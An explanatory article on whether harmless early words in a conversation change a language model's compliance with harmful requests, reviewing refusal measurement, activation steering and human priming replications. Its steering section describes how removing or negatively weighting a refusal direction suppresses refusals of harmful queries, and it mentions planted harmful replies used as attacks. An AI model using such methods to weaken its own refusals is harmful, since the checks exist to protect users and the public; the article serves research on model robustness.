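# Lexical priming in language models: whether innocuous early words change later compliance with harmful requests

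## The question and the terms it needs

Priming is the effect that an earlier word or text has on the response to a later one. Psychologists first studied it in people, who recognise a word faster just after a related word. A bolder claim, that incidental words also change how people later behave, has mostly failed to replicate. Everything that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce also depends on the text before it. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. The question is whether a few harmless words near the start of a conversation can make a later refusal more or less likely, and few experiments have tested exactly that.

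In the first of two invented conversations, a user asks a model to correct the spelling in a paragraph about a community kitchen, which contains words like "welcome", "share" and "open". In the second, the paragraph has the same length and number of spelling mistakes, but it describes a records office and contains words like "sealed", "guard" and "closed". Both users then ask the same two questions about train times and finish by asking, in identical wording, for help with a type of fraud. Suppose a researcher runs each conversation a thousand times, and the model helps with the fraud in 155 runs of the kitchen conversation and 100 runs of the records office one.

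That difference would count as priming. The kitchen paragraph is the prime, the earlier text whose effect the researcher measures, and the fraud request is the target, the later text on which the effect shows. The records office paragraph is a matched control, a comparison text that resembles the prime in length, form and position but lacks the property under test. A single pair of paragraphs would be weak evidence about welcoming words in general, because the difference could come from something else peculiar to those two texts. The researcher would need many paragraphs of each kind and many requests.

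The comparison also doesn't show whether the kitchen paragraph raised the number of harmful answers or the records office paragraph lowered it. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, faced the same problem when they tested whether models reuse the grammar of a preceding sentence. They compared completions after a prime with completions after the alternative construction, after a sentence with neither construction, and after nothing. For the fraud request, a third, bland paragraph would be a better baseline than no paragraph, because deleting the paragraph also deletes a polite request and a helpful reply.

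### What a model does with a conversation

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces the next token. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The kitchen paragraph is therefore still part of the input when the model begins to answer the fraud request, though it may be missing if the conversation is very long. ChatGPT cuts conversations that exceed the model's limit and gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. A prime that is no longer in the context can't directly affect the answer.

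In a chat, the software applies this process to text formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model continues the assistant's turn, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training then adjusts its weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants, including refusals of harmful requests.

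Pre-training gives a reason to expect priming, because models learn to predict words from other words that often appear with them. Post-training should reduce it, because a well-trained model's refusals should depend on what the user is asking for, not on the vocabulary of an unrelated paragraph about a kitchen. Experiments are needed to determine how much sensitivity to wording remains after post-training.

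### Refusal and the compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, calculate it as one minus the share of requests refused, and use a second model to identify refusals. Any answer that the second model does not label a refusal counts as compliance, which could include a vague answer or one that misses the point. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) collected responses from nine models and found a range of ways to hold back besides refusing outright.

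The wording of refusals has also changed quickly. Models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), and by early 2026 the figure was 0–4%. A researcher who relied on apologies to detect refusals would now mistake nearly all refusals for compliance. Comparisons within one study, using one judge and one model, are safer than comparisons of raw rates between studies. Even within one study, a poor judge could misclassify refusals if a prime changed only their tone.

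### Four things early text can do

Early text can make related words more likely, give evidence about the situation, instruct the model, or set an example. Strictly speaking, only the first is lexical priming, but many studies that use the word "priming" test one of the other three.

BERT, an older model that fills in a missing word, provides a clean example of association. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes how Misra and colleagues put the single word "airplane" before a sentence about what the speaker wants to become. BERT then gave "pilot" a higher probability than it did with no added word or with an unrelated one such as "table". The added word contained no claim or request. The kitchen paragraph would work the same way if "welcome" and "open" made the opening words of a helpful reply more probable.

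Evidence is different because the developer may want it to change the answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* presented queries without a motive, with a benign motive and with a malicious one. Of these queries, 440 look harmful on their own but become harmless once the reader knows the circumstances. A model that answers more of them after a benign explanation has used relevant information, though the explanation may be false. If the kitchen paragraph had mentioned that its author trains bank staff to recognise fraud, a higher compliance rate would no longer indicate priming.

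An instruction tells the model what to do. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* treats unquoted text in system, developer and user messages as possible instructions. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. Quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages carry no authority by default. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values. Under the 2025 rules, a sentence such as "answer every question in full" would be an instruction if the user wrote it directly, but only text to proofread if it appeared in a quoted paragraph the user wanted checked. A model may not follow this distinction in practice, so an experiment on priming has to leave out such sentences even when they are quoted.

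Examples work through the pattern of an exchange. Dai and Patel place demonstrations, which are example exchanges, in the context as earlier turns of the chat. In their benign demonstrations, a user asks for something harmless and the assistant helps. They consider the possibility that such exchanges "prime a cooperative disposition", but the context there supplies a record of an assistant that keeps saying yes, regardless of the wording. The assistant's spelling correction in the two invented conversations is also this kind of example, but it occurs in both, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Some papers, including *Response Attack* (2025), also use "priming" for harmful replies planted in the conversation, which are not innocuous text.

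In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) study what they call subliminal cues, choices of content or wording that neither tell the model which answer to give nor provide evidence about the question. This category is close to the one needed here, but it is broader than lexical priming because a cue can be a typo or a choice between two paraphrases, with no evident link in meaning to the question that follows.

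A serious objection to sorting early text into these categories is that the model may not process them differently. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats in-context learning, in which the context changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, as the accumulation of evidence for some underlying concept, such as a persona. On that account, welcoming words could raise the compliance rate because they are more common in text where an obliging character is speaking, which would make association a weak form of evidence. The four categories are still useful for describing what a researcher put into the context, and they matter for judging the result. A developer would want a model to use a relevant fact about the user, but would not want its refusals to depend on the word "welcome".

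Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, use "lexical priming" in a different sense, for a theory that the British linguist Michael Hoey set out in *Lexical Priming* (2005). In his *Foreword* to a later collection of papers on the theory, Hoey (2017) describes how a person who repeatedly meets a word in similar contexts comes to associate it with the recurring features of those contexts, and then reproduces them. The theory is meant to explain collocation, the tendency of certain words to appear together. It concerns expectations that build up over years of reading and listening, and the nearest counterpart in a model is pre-training. It does not predict whether one paragraph changes a refusal a few turns later.

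### Activation directions and steering

Counting refusals shows whether a prime changed the answer, but not what changed inside the model. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers look for activation directions, which are directions in the space of these numbers that track a property such as refusal. To find the one for refusal, they usually subtract the average activations on a set of harmless requests from the average on a set of harmful ones. How far a new request's activations lie along that direction roughly measures the property.

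Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the operation for refusal as x′ = x + c·r, where x is the activation, r the refusal direction and c the strength of the push. According to the paper, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a positive c makes models refuse even harmless queries. A negative c, or removing the part of the activation along r, suppresses refusals of harmful queries. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

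Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to control refusals with sets of one to five directions in two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. A single direction was enough to both produce and suppress refusals that come from safety training, and extra directions added little. Even five directions did not give reliable control when an instruction told the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Refusals that follow from an instruction may therefore look different inside the model from those that safety training produces.

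Other properties also have directions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, find a direction for how assistant-like a model currently is by subtracting the average activation of many role-played characters from that of the model's default assistant. They steer the model by adding to its activations along this direction, and also by limiting them to a normal range. *Genesis Steering* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Early text could therefore weaken refusal without changing how harmful the model represents the request to be, or it could make the model represent the request as less harmful. Either change could raise the compliance rate, so the rate alone would not show which had occurred.

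### Log-odds and baselines

In the invented experiment, the compliance rate rose from 10% to 15.5%. If the model had helped with half of the requests without the prime, a prime of the same strength would have raised the rate by many more percentage points. Log-odds make the two cases comparable. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 10% has log-odds of about −2.2 and 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises the first rate to 15.5% and the second to about 62%.

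| Compliance rate before | After a push of 0.5 | Rise in percentage points | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 | about 5,000 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 | about 580 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | about 250 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | about 860 |

The last column gives the number of independent answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting the push at the usual 5% significance level. If a model almost never complies, a test with a few hundred requests would probably not detect the push, even from a prime strong enough to change another model's compliance rate by twelve percentage points.

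Log-odds also suit the idea that separate influences add up. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the log-odds of a concept after some text are the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the text if the concept holds divided by its probability if the concept does not. Text that is 1.65 times as probable if the concept holds adds 0.5, whatever the starting point, and steering shifts the starting point. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also measure their cues in log-odds, which they can calculate directly from the model's probabilities because their questions allow only two answers, each a word or a digit. Compliance is a property of a whole reply, so researchers usually have to generate many replies and count how many comply. If all the replies are refusals, the observed log-odds of compliance are minus infinity, and the experiment can only put an upper limit on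 the compliance rate.

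## Doctor and nurse: word priming in people and in language models

Word priming is the best established kind of priming. People recognise "doctor" slightly faster next to "nurse" than next to "butter", and language models give many words a higher probability after a related word. Researchers later adapted the design of the human experiments, and even their word lists, to test models.

### The lexical decision task

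In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and press a key to say whether it is a word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, gave twelve high school students a version that showed two strings at once, one above the other. The students pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise, and a timer measured their response times to the nearest millisecond. The non-words were pronounceable and looked like English. "Marb", for example, differs from "mark" by one letter.

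Half of the word pairs were common associations, such as bread–butter and nurse–doctor. The researchers made the other half by shuffling the second words, which gave pairs such as bread–doctor and nurse–butter. The control is well matched because both conditions contain the same words and differ only in the pairing. Students took 855 milliseconds on average to accept an associated pair and 940 to accept an unassociated one. Eleven of the twelve students showed a difference of more than 30 milliseconds, and the faster responses did not come with more errors.

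In a second experiment, twelve other students pressed "same" if the strings were both words or both non-words, and "different" otherwise. They took 1,055 milliseconds for associated pairs and 1,172 for unassociated ones. Neither task required the students to compare the words' meanings, but the association still affected their responses.

Because the two strings appeared at the same time, neither was strictly a prime. The students seem to have read the top one first, since they rejected a pair containing one word and one non-word 183 milliseconds faster when the non-word was on top. Later experiments usually show the prime alone and then the target, so that researchers can vary the delay between them.

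### Spreading activation and expectancy

The standard explanation is spreading activation, in which memory is a network of links between related concepts. Reading "nurse" activates the concept of a nurse, some of the activation spreads to "doctor", and the reader then needs less information from the page to recognise that word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt considered this idea alongside another, in which memory works like a magnetic tape and takes longer to reach a distant location than a near one. Their data did not distinguish between the two. In other theories there are no links, and "dog" makes "cat" easier to recognise because the two concepts share features such as fur and claws.

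Expectancy is a different process, in which someone who notices that related words often follow each other can start to guess the next word. The psychologist James Neely separated expectancy from spreading activation in 1977 by setting them against each other. He told participants to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the prime "body". When the target came 250 milliseconds after the prime, they were faster on "heart", which is related to "body" but which they had no reason to expect, and not yet any faster on "door". When the delay was 700 milliseconds, they were faster on "door" and slower on "heart". Spreading activation had acted quickly and against the instructions, while expectancy needed more time and then overrode it.

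The effect of association also fades quickly. The Semantic Priming Project, a large study of English speakers, measured it at two delays. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in standard deviations of response time. When the target appeared 1,200 milliseconds after the prime instead of 200, the effect was about a quarter smaller, falling from 0.21 to 0.16 for the strongest associates and from 0.14 to 0.10 for weaker ones.

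We can't use these figures to predict how long a prime lasts in a language model, because a person has to remember a word that has left the screen, while a model still has the word in its context. For a model, the distance that matters is the amount of text between prime and target, so a pause between two messages makes no difference if the text stays the same.

### Why the effect replicates

Buchanan and colleagues carried out the largest test so far, analysing data from 25,163 people across 19 languages. The journal accepted their plan before they collected any data, which left little room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Each participant made at most about 800 decisions, including 75 on targets that followed a related word and 75 on targets that followed an unrelated one. People responded about 31 milliseconds, or 0.12 standard deviations, faster after a related word. The effect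 appeared in all 19 languages and ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations.

This is much less than the 85 milliseconds Meyer and Schvaneveldt found in 1971, but close to the 23 to 25 milliseconds the Semantic Priming Project found. The choice of words probably explains part of the gap. Meyer and Schvaneveldt paired each prime with the most common or second most common word people say when they hear it, whereas Buchanan and colleagues chose pairs by a computed measure of similarity. Buchanan's participants also had to respond to the prime, which lengthened the delay.

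The experiments can detect such a small effect because each person provides many responses in both conditions, as Pashler, Coburn and Harris explain in *Priming of Social Distance?* (2012). A slow reader is slow after both related and unrelated words, so subtracting each person's average for one condition from their average for the other removes most of the difference between slow and fast readers. Averaging over many trials also reduces the effect of brief distractions. In one experiment they reanalysed, 80 people each gave 80 responses per condition. The effect was highly significant, but its Cohen's d, the difference between conditions divided by the variation across people, was only 0.06. If each person had taken part in only one condition, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would have required about 4,400 people per group. Behaviour priming, the disputed claim that incidental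 words change what people go on to do, has no comparable record of replication.

The average priming effect is reliable, but its size for a particular word or person is less so. Buchanan and colleagues split their data in half and measured how well the halves agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability was 0.56 for individual words and 0.08 for individual people, so a person's score in one half barely predicted their score in the other. They estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.80 for words would take about 557 participants per word in each condition.

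Experiments on refusals can use this design. If each harmful request is tested separately after the kitchen paragraph and after the records office paragraph, it serves as its own control. Repeated runs average out the randomness in how the model picks tokens, but they don't replace testing many different paragraphs and requests.

### One word in front of a sentence

The example in which "airplane" makes "pilot" more probable comes from *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2020). The researchers took their word pairs from the Semantic Priming Project and tested two versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million weights. Both are tiny by current standards and can't hold a conversation, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its design is still a good template for measuring the effect of a single word.

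They placed a related or an unrelated word, followed by a full stop, before a sentence with a gap. They then compared the probability of the target in the gap, using the measure

F = log₂ P(target | related prime, sentence) − log₂ P(target | unrelated prime, sentence).

A value of 1 means the target is twice as probable after the related prime as after the unrelated one, and a value below 0 means it is less probable after the related prime.

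Misra and colleagues also varied how much the sentence narrowed down the missing word. Almost any object fits "He lost the ___ yesterday", but few fit "She opened the door using a ___". They scored each sentence by the probability of BERT's top prediction, averaged over the two versions, and tested 2,112 sets of target and primes in sentences across the whole range. Priming was clearest in sentences where many words fit the gap, and it shrank as the sentence became more informative. In the most informative sentences, a related prime often lowered the probability of the target, an effect they call distraction.

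Some of the shrinkage may come from the measure. A target with a probability of 90% can't become twice as probable. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds gives an F of about 0.7 if the target starts at 1%, but less than 0.1 if it starts at 90%. But this ceiling can't explain distraction, because it limits increases and can't cause decreases.

If chat models behave similarly, a stray word should matter most when the rest of the context leaves the answer open. A plainly harmful request gives a well-trained model strong grounds to refuse, so it resembles the sentence about opening the door more than the one about losing something. A prime would have more effect on the response to a borderline request. This is only an analogy, since Misra and colleagues measured the choice of a single word.

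A prime can nevertheless override a strong clue. Misra and colleagues describe an experiment by Kassner and Schütze in which the larger BERT completed "Platonism is named after" with "Plato", but with "Cicero" when the text began with "Cicero?". The prime was itself the wrong answer, so BERT could have made the error by repeating it, without any association between different words.

### Priming in generated sentences

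BERT assigned probabilities to words that the researchers had chosen. The September 2026 study by Pucci and colleagues instead let models write freely and counted what they wrote. It covered seven base models, which have had no post-training, from four families: Phi-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, two of EuroLLM and two of Qwen3. The models had between 1.7 and 9 billion weights.

English has two common ways to describe a transfer. "The woman gave the book to the man" uses a prepositional object, and "The woman gave the man the book" uses a double object. Pucci and colleagues gave each model a complete sentence as the prime, followed by the start of another, such as "The student sent the". The model continued the text, and a BERT-based classifier labelled the first completed sentence as prepositional, double-object or neither.

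In the unrelated condition, the prime and the new sentence had little in common except possibly their construction. In the coherent condition, the new sentence began with the last animate noun in the prime. After a prime about giving a toy to a man, for instance, the model had to continue "The man sent the". The published rates, averaged over the seven models, are as follows.

| Text before the new sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
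|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither construction | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| An unrelated sentence with the other construction | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| An unrelated sentence with the same construction | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A coherent sentence with the same construction | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Sentence structure has its own effect. When the prime used the same construction rather than the other one, prepositional completions rose by about 7 percentage points and double-object completions by about 5, and both rose in every model. Pucci and colleagues note that the double-object construction gained more relative to its starting rate. On the log-odds scale, the averages in the table imply an increase of about 0.4 for the prepositional construction and 0.8 for the double object. The double object, the rarer construction, therefore responded more strongly, as it also does in people.

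A large part of the rise does not depend on copying the construction. Prepositional completions were more than twice as common after a double-object prime as after a sentence with neither construction. Both constructions describe someone transferring something to someone else, so a model that has just processed one such event may be more likely to describe another. Without the double-object comparison, a researcher would have attributed the whole rise to grammar.

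Coherence further raised the log-odds of a prepositional completion by about 0.3 and of a double-object completion by about 1.0. The double-object increase appeared in all seven models, but the prepositional increase in the larger Gemma model was too small to distinguish from chance. The coherent sentences also repeated a noun from the prime, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a connected story from that of a repeated word.

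Pucci and colleagues then compared completions that reused the prime's construction with completions that followed the same kind of prime but did not reuse its construction. Those that reused it were closer to the prime in meaning and shared more words with it, and the difference was larger for word overlap. In the unrelated condition, Cohen's d was between 0.44 and 0.70 for one measure of meaning and between 0.83 and 1.14 for word overlap. Coherent primes increased the difference in word overlap but not the difference in similarity of meaning.

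These comparisons do not show that repeated words cause repeated grammar, or the reverse, because the models' outputs determined how the completions were grouped. Some of the overlap is also automatic, since a sentence that copies the prepositional construction will usually copy the word "to" with it. For the double object, which needs no such word, the rise in similarity of meaning after unrelated primes was less consistent.

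The researchers also labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand, but this evidence was weaker. Only Phi-2 produced reliably more matching completions after an unrelated prepositional prime than with no prime, and no model did so after an unrelated double-object prime. Coherence reliably increased double-object completions in two of the three models. Pucci and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the smaller sample. That is plausible for the double object, which is rare, but less convincing for the prepositional construction, because a rise from 9% to 27% should usually be detectable with 100 completions per condition.

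The classifier may be part of the reason. Human annotators agreed with only 50% to 72% of its prepositional labels, depending on the model. Errors that were equally common in every condition would not create a priming effect, but they could inflate one if certain primes led models to write more sentences that only look prepositional, such as "A lady threw a veil over him". The direction of the main result is consistent across models, but its size is less certain than the number of completions suggests.

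### Words that resemble their context

Experiments with chosen primes don't show how much association matters in ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* studies this through correlations, using tens of thousands of words in natural sentences and more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during pre-training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. For each word, the researchers computed how similar its meaning was to the average meaning of the words before it. They represented meanings as lists of numbers from a separate, simpler program.

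Models tend to give higher probabilities to words that are similar to the context, but similarity may not be the cause. A common word is probable almost anywhere, and a model could have memorised a familiar phrase of related words, such as "bread and butter". The study therefore controlled for each word's frequency and for how often it follows the previous four words in a large collection of text. Similarity to the context still predicted the models' probabilities. This relationship appeared early in training and persisted to the end.

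The study also cites evidence that larger models, and models with more training data, still favour words related to their context even where those words are wrong. Favouring related words usually helps prediction, because coherent text tends to stay on its subject. It is a fault only when the model chooses a related word that doesn't fit the meaning of the text.

The researchers point out that there is no direct evidence that similarity itself causes the predictions. Swapping "table" for "airplane" shows that the word affects the prediction, but the two words differ in more than their similarity to "pilot". The study also used short, standalone sentences, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of a word several turns back in a conversation.

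### Induction heads

How repetition works is better understood than how association works. The language models behind chatbots contain attention heads, components that use information from earlier tokens when processing a later one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "community kitchen" appears early in a text and "community" appears again later, the induction head uses the earlier phrase to raise the probability that "kitchen" comes next.

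The circuit needs at least two steps. First, an attention head in an earlier layer adds some information about the preceding token to each token's activations, so the activations at "kitchen" now include information about "community". When "community" comes up again, the induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that information and copies its token, "kitchen", into the prediction. This works for any pair of tokens, including names that never appeared together in training, because it relies on the current context and not on a memorised phrase.

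*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* cites research reporting that induction heads appear only after a model has learned which words commonly follow each other in its training data. That research also links induction heads to in-context learning more broadly. Induction heads could help explain why the models that Pucci and colleagues studied repeated words from the prime, though Pucci and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings.

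In a chat, induction heads could also affect how a reply begins, because the software places the same marker before each of the assistant's turns. If the assistant's first reply opened with "Here is", an induction head could match the new marker to the earlier one and raise the probability that the next reply also starts with "Here", even when the request is harmful. This effect would come from the assistant's earlier answer, not from the words in the user's paragraph.

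Simple copying can't explain why "airplane" makes "pilot" easier to predict, because "pilot" does not occur earlier in the text. It also can't explain why a model reuses a grammatical construction with different nouns and verbs. Those effects require some representation of meaning or structure. Researchers have proposed other mechanisms for more abstract patterns, such as task vectors, which are internal summaries of what a set of examples has in common.

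### From a likelier word to a harmful answer

Most of the primes in these experiments were innocuous enough for this question, but they were not early enough, because the target usually came in the same sentence or the next one. The outcome measured was even less like compliance with harmful requests. Pucci and colleagues mention the safety of models' answers as one reason to study the wording of a context, but their base models had no trained refusals for a prime to weaken.

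A prime could affect compliance by changing how a reply opens, since each token influences the ones after it. Suppose the kitchen paragraph doubles the probability that a reply to the fraud request begins with "Happy", from 0.5% to 1%. This would be a substantial effect by Misra and colleagues' measure, with an F of 1. If the prime acts only through that first word, the compliance rate can rise by at most half a percentage point, even if every additional reply that begins with "Happy" helps with the fraud. Some of those replies would instead be friendlier refusals that offer to explain how banks detect fraud.

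## Words about old age and walking speed: priming of behaviour and its failed replications

Behaviour priming is the claim that incidental words change what people do. It is the closest human counterpart to the idea that a paragraph about a kitchen could make a model more willing to help with fraud. Independent teams have mostly failed to replicate the effect, and the reasons for those failures also apply to experiments on models.

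### The walking study

*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) reports the best-known example. The researchers gave students at New York University what they described as a language test. Each of its 30 items had five jumbled words, and the student had to make a grammatical sentence from four of them. One group's test contained 28 words that people associate with old age, including "Florida", "bingo", "grey", "retired" and "wrinkle". The other group's test had neutral words instead, such as "thirsty", "clean" and "private". The researchers left out every word about slowness because they wanted to know whether the stereotype of an old person would evoke slowness by itself.

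When a student had finished, the experimenter thanked them and mentioned that the lift was down the hall. A member of the research team sat in the corridor, pretending to wait for a professor, and timed the student's walk over 9.75 metres with a hidden stopwatch. In the first experiment, with 30 students, those who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average and the others took 7.30. A second experiment with 30 new students gave almost the same averages, 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

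Bargh and colleagues used further groups of students to rule out two simpler explanations, that participants had noticed the old-age theme and that the words had made them sad. Only one of 19 students noticed any connection between the words and old age, and that student couldn't say how the words might affect behaviour. Another 33 rated their mood after the test, and those who had read the old-age words were, if anything, in a better mood.

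Bargh and colleagues' explanation builds on the psychologist William James's idea that thinking of an action makes a person more likely to perform it. In their account, the words activate the stereotype of an old person, which includes slowness, and the thought of slowness slows the walk. They thought words could prompt a behaviour only if it suited the situation, as a relaxed pace suits a walk to the lift. They expected no such effect from pictures of popcorn flashed during a film, because leaving to buy popcorn conflicts with watching the film.

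Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to refusals, because it tested whether words can weaken a social norm. After unscrambling sentences with words about rudeness, politeness or neither, 34 students had to wait while the experimenter talked to someone else. Students in the rudeness group interrupted after 326 seconds on average, compared with 558 seconds in the politeness group. But only 13 of the 34 students interrupted within the ten-minute limit, so the result depends on very few people.

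The size of the walking effect is a reason to doubt it. Pashler and colleagues put its Cohen's d at 1.06, compared with 0.06 for a word recognition experiment. Priming slow walking involves every step that priming word recognition does and several more, because the reader also has to connect old people with slowness and then adjust their own pace. Other influences can interfere at each step, so the effect on walking should be smaller.

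### Sensors, stopwatches and expectations

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking study in Brussels with 120 French-speaking students. They replaced the stopwatch with two infrared sensors 9.75 metres apart. The four experimenters did not know the original study, and the students took the test out of a closed envelope themselves. Students who read old-age words took an average of 6.27 seconds to walk between the sensors, and the others took 6.39 seconds.

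The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower after the old-age words. This excludes the slowing of nearly one second that Bargh and colleagues reported, but not a slowing of 0.2 seconds.

Doyen and colleagues then tested whether experimenters could produce the effect themselves. Ten new experimenters tested 50 new students, and this time they knew which students had read the old-age words. Half of the experimenters had heard in a one-hour briefing that these students would walk more slowly, and the other half that they would walk faster. To make the story convincing, the first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who posed as a student and behaved as predicted. The experimenters also timed the walks with a stopwatch, because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable.

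| Experimenter expected old-age words to make students | Timed by | After old-age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The stopwatch times matched what the experimenters expected in both groups. According to the sensors, students walked more slowly after old-age words only when the experimenter expected them to, and they never walked faster. The apparent gain of 0.63 seconds in the last row came from errors in using the stopwatch.

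The experimenters' expectations also affected how fast the students walked, whichever words the students had read. The sensors recorded an average of 6.75 seconds for students whose experimenter expected them to walk slowly and 6.04 seconds for the rest. This gap was larger than any between students who read old-age words and those who read neutral words. Doyen and colleagues suggest that the experimenters behaved differently depending on what they expected, and that the students picked up on this.

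The evidence doesn't establish that an experimenter's expectations produced the original result. According to the 1996 paper, the experimenter packed the tests in advance and picked a packet at random, so Doyen and colleagues are wrong to write that it reported no precautions to keep the person who gave out the test unaware of its contents. This precaution may not have been enough, since Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the sheet revealed which version a student had. The 1996 paper doesn't report whether the experimenter saw the sheets.

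The second Brussels experiment is also small, with about 12 students for each combination of words and expectation. The sensors recorded a slowing of 0.43 seconds under one expectation and 0.06 seconds under the other. Judging by the published figures, the two effects differ by less than two standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment does firmly establish that a person timing with a stopwatch can record a priming effect that did not happen.

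FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one other attempt to repeat the walking study, by Pashler and colleagues in 2011, which also failed.

### Other failed replications

Goal priming is the claim that words or pictures can give people a goal without their knowledge. In a 2001 study by Bargh and others, students searched a puzzle for words such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", and then did better on further puzzles than students who had searched for neutral words. Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated this in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), using sealed puzzles that students drew from a box so that the experimenter couldn't know who had which version. In an analysis of 98 students, the achievement group found an average of 17.8 of 30 hidden words and the neutral group found 19.4, a small difference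 that was opposite to the predicted direction and compatible with chance. A second attempt, with 66 students, added a five-minute delay, which had strengthened the effect in the original study, but also found no benefit.

Pashler and colleagues tested the claim that people feel less close to their families after plotting two distant points on graph paper, a form of priming that uses no words. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their closeness at 5.36 after plotting distant points and 5.39 after plotting near ones. A related claim, that the same task changes people's estimates of the calories in unhealthy food, did not replicate either.

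The experiment most like the kitchen example tested whether words about cooperation make people more cooperative. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The original study reported an effect with 56 participants. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated it with 346 Argentine students. They registered their plan in advance and asked other local students which Spanish words suggested cooperation or competition. The two groups differed by 0.13 points on a five-point scale of intentions, a gap that chance would often produce.

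Several laboratories have also jointly repeated a 1979 study by Srull and Wyer, in which people who unscrambled sentences about hostile acts then judged an ambiguous character called Donald to be more hostile. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, put the original effect at about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) describes a joint attempt in which one outcome moved reliably in the predicted direction, but the researchers concluded that the method does not produce an effect that is "practically and routinely detectable". They were measuring judgements about someone else, which should be easier to influence than behaviour. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, report that a large joint attempt to replicate money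 priming, the claim that reminders of money make people work harder and help less, also failed.

### How a literature can overstate an effect

Nearly all the original studies reported success, which can happen even when the true effect is small or absent. Suppose old-age words slow people's walk by 0.3 seconds, and walking times have a standard deviation of one second across people, so Cohen's d is 0.3. A hundred laboratories each test 30 people with old-age words and 30 with neutral words, and count only a significant slowing as a success.

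Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Shanks and Vadillo calculate that this design has 31% power, so about 31 laboratories succeed and 69 fail. To reach significance, a laboratory has to observe a d of at least 0.43, which is more than the true value. The successful laboratories therefore overestimate the effect even if they do nothing wrong, and their average d is about 0.6. If journals accept only their results, this publication bias will make readers think the effect is twice as large as it is.

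If the words have no effect, about five of the hundred laboratories still find a significant slowing by chance, and their average d is about 0.54. A reader who sees only the published studies, and doesn't know how many laboratories tried, can hardly distinguish a small effect from none. Larger studies would solve most of this problem. With about 140 people per group, the power to detect a d of 0.3 rises to 80%, and the successful studies overestimate the effect only slightly.

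Researchers can unintentionally make false positives more common by waiting until they have seen the data to decide which of several outcomes to report, which participants to exclude or when to stop collecting data. Far more than 5% of studies of a non-existent effect will then produce a significant result.

Publication bias makes the published effects larger in small studies than in large ones, because a small study needs a larger observed effect to reach significance. If a literature shows this pattern, small studies with nonsignificant results are probably missing from it.

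### The dispute over the averages

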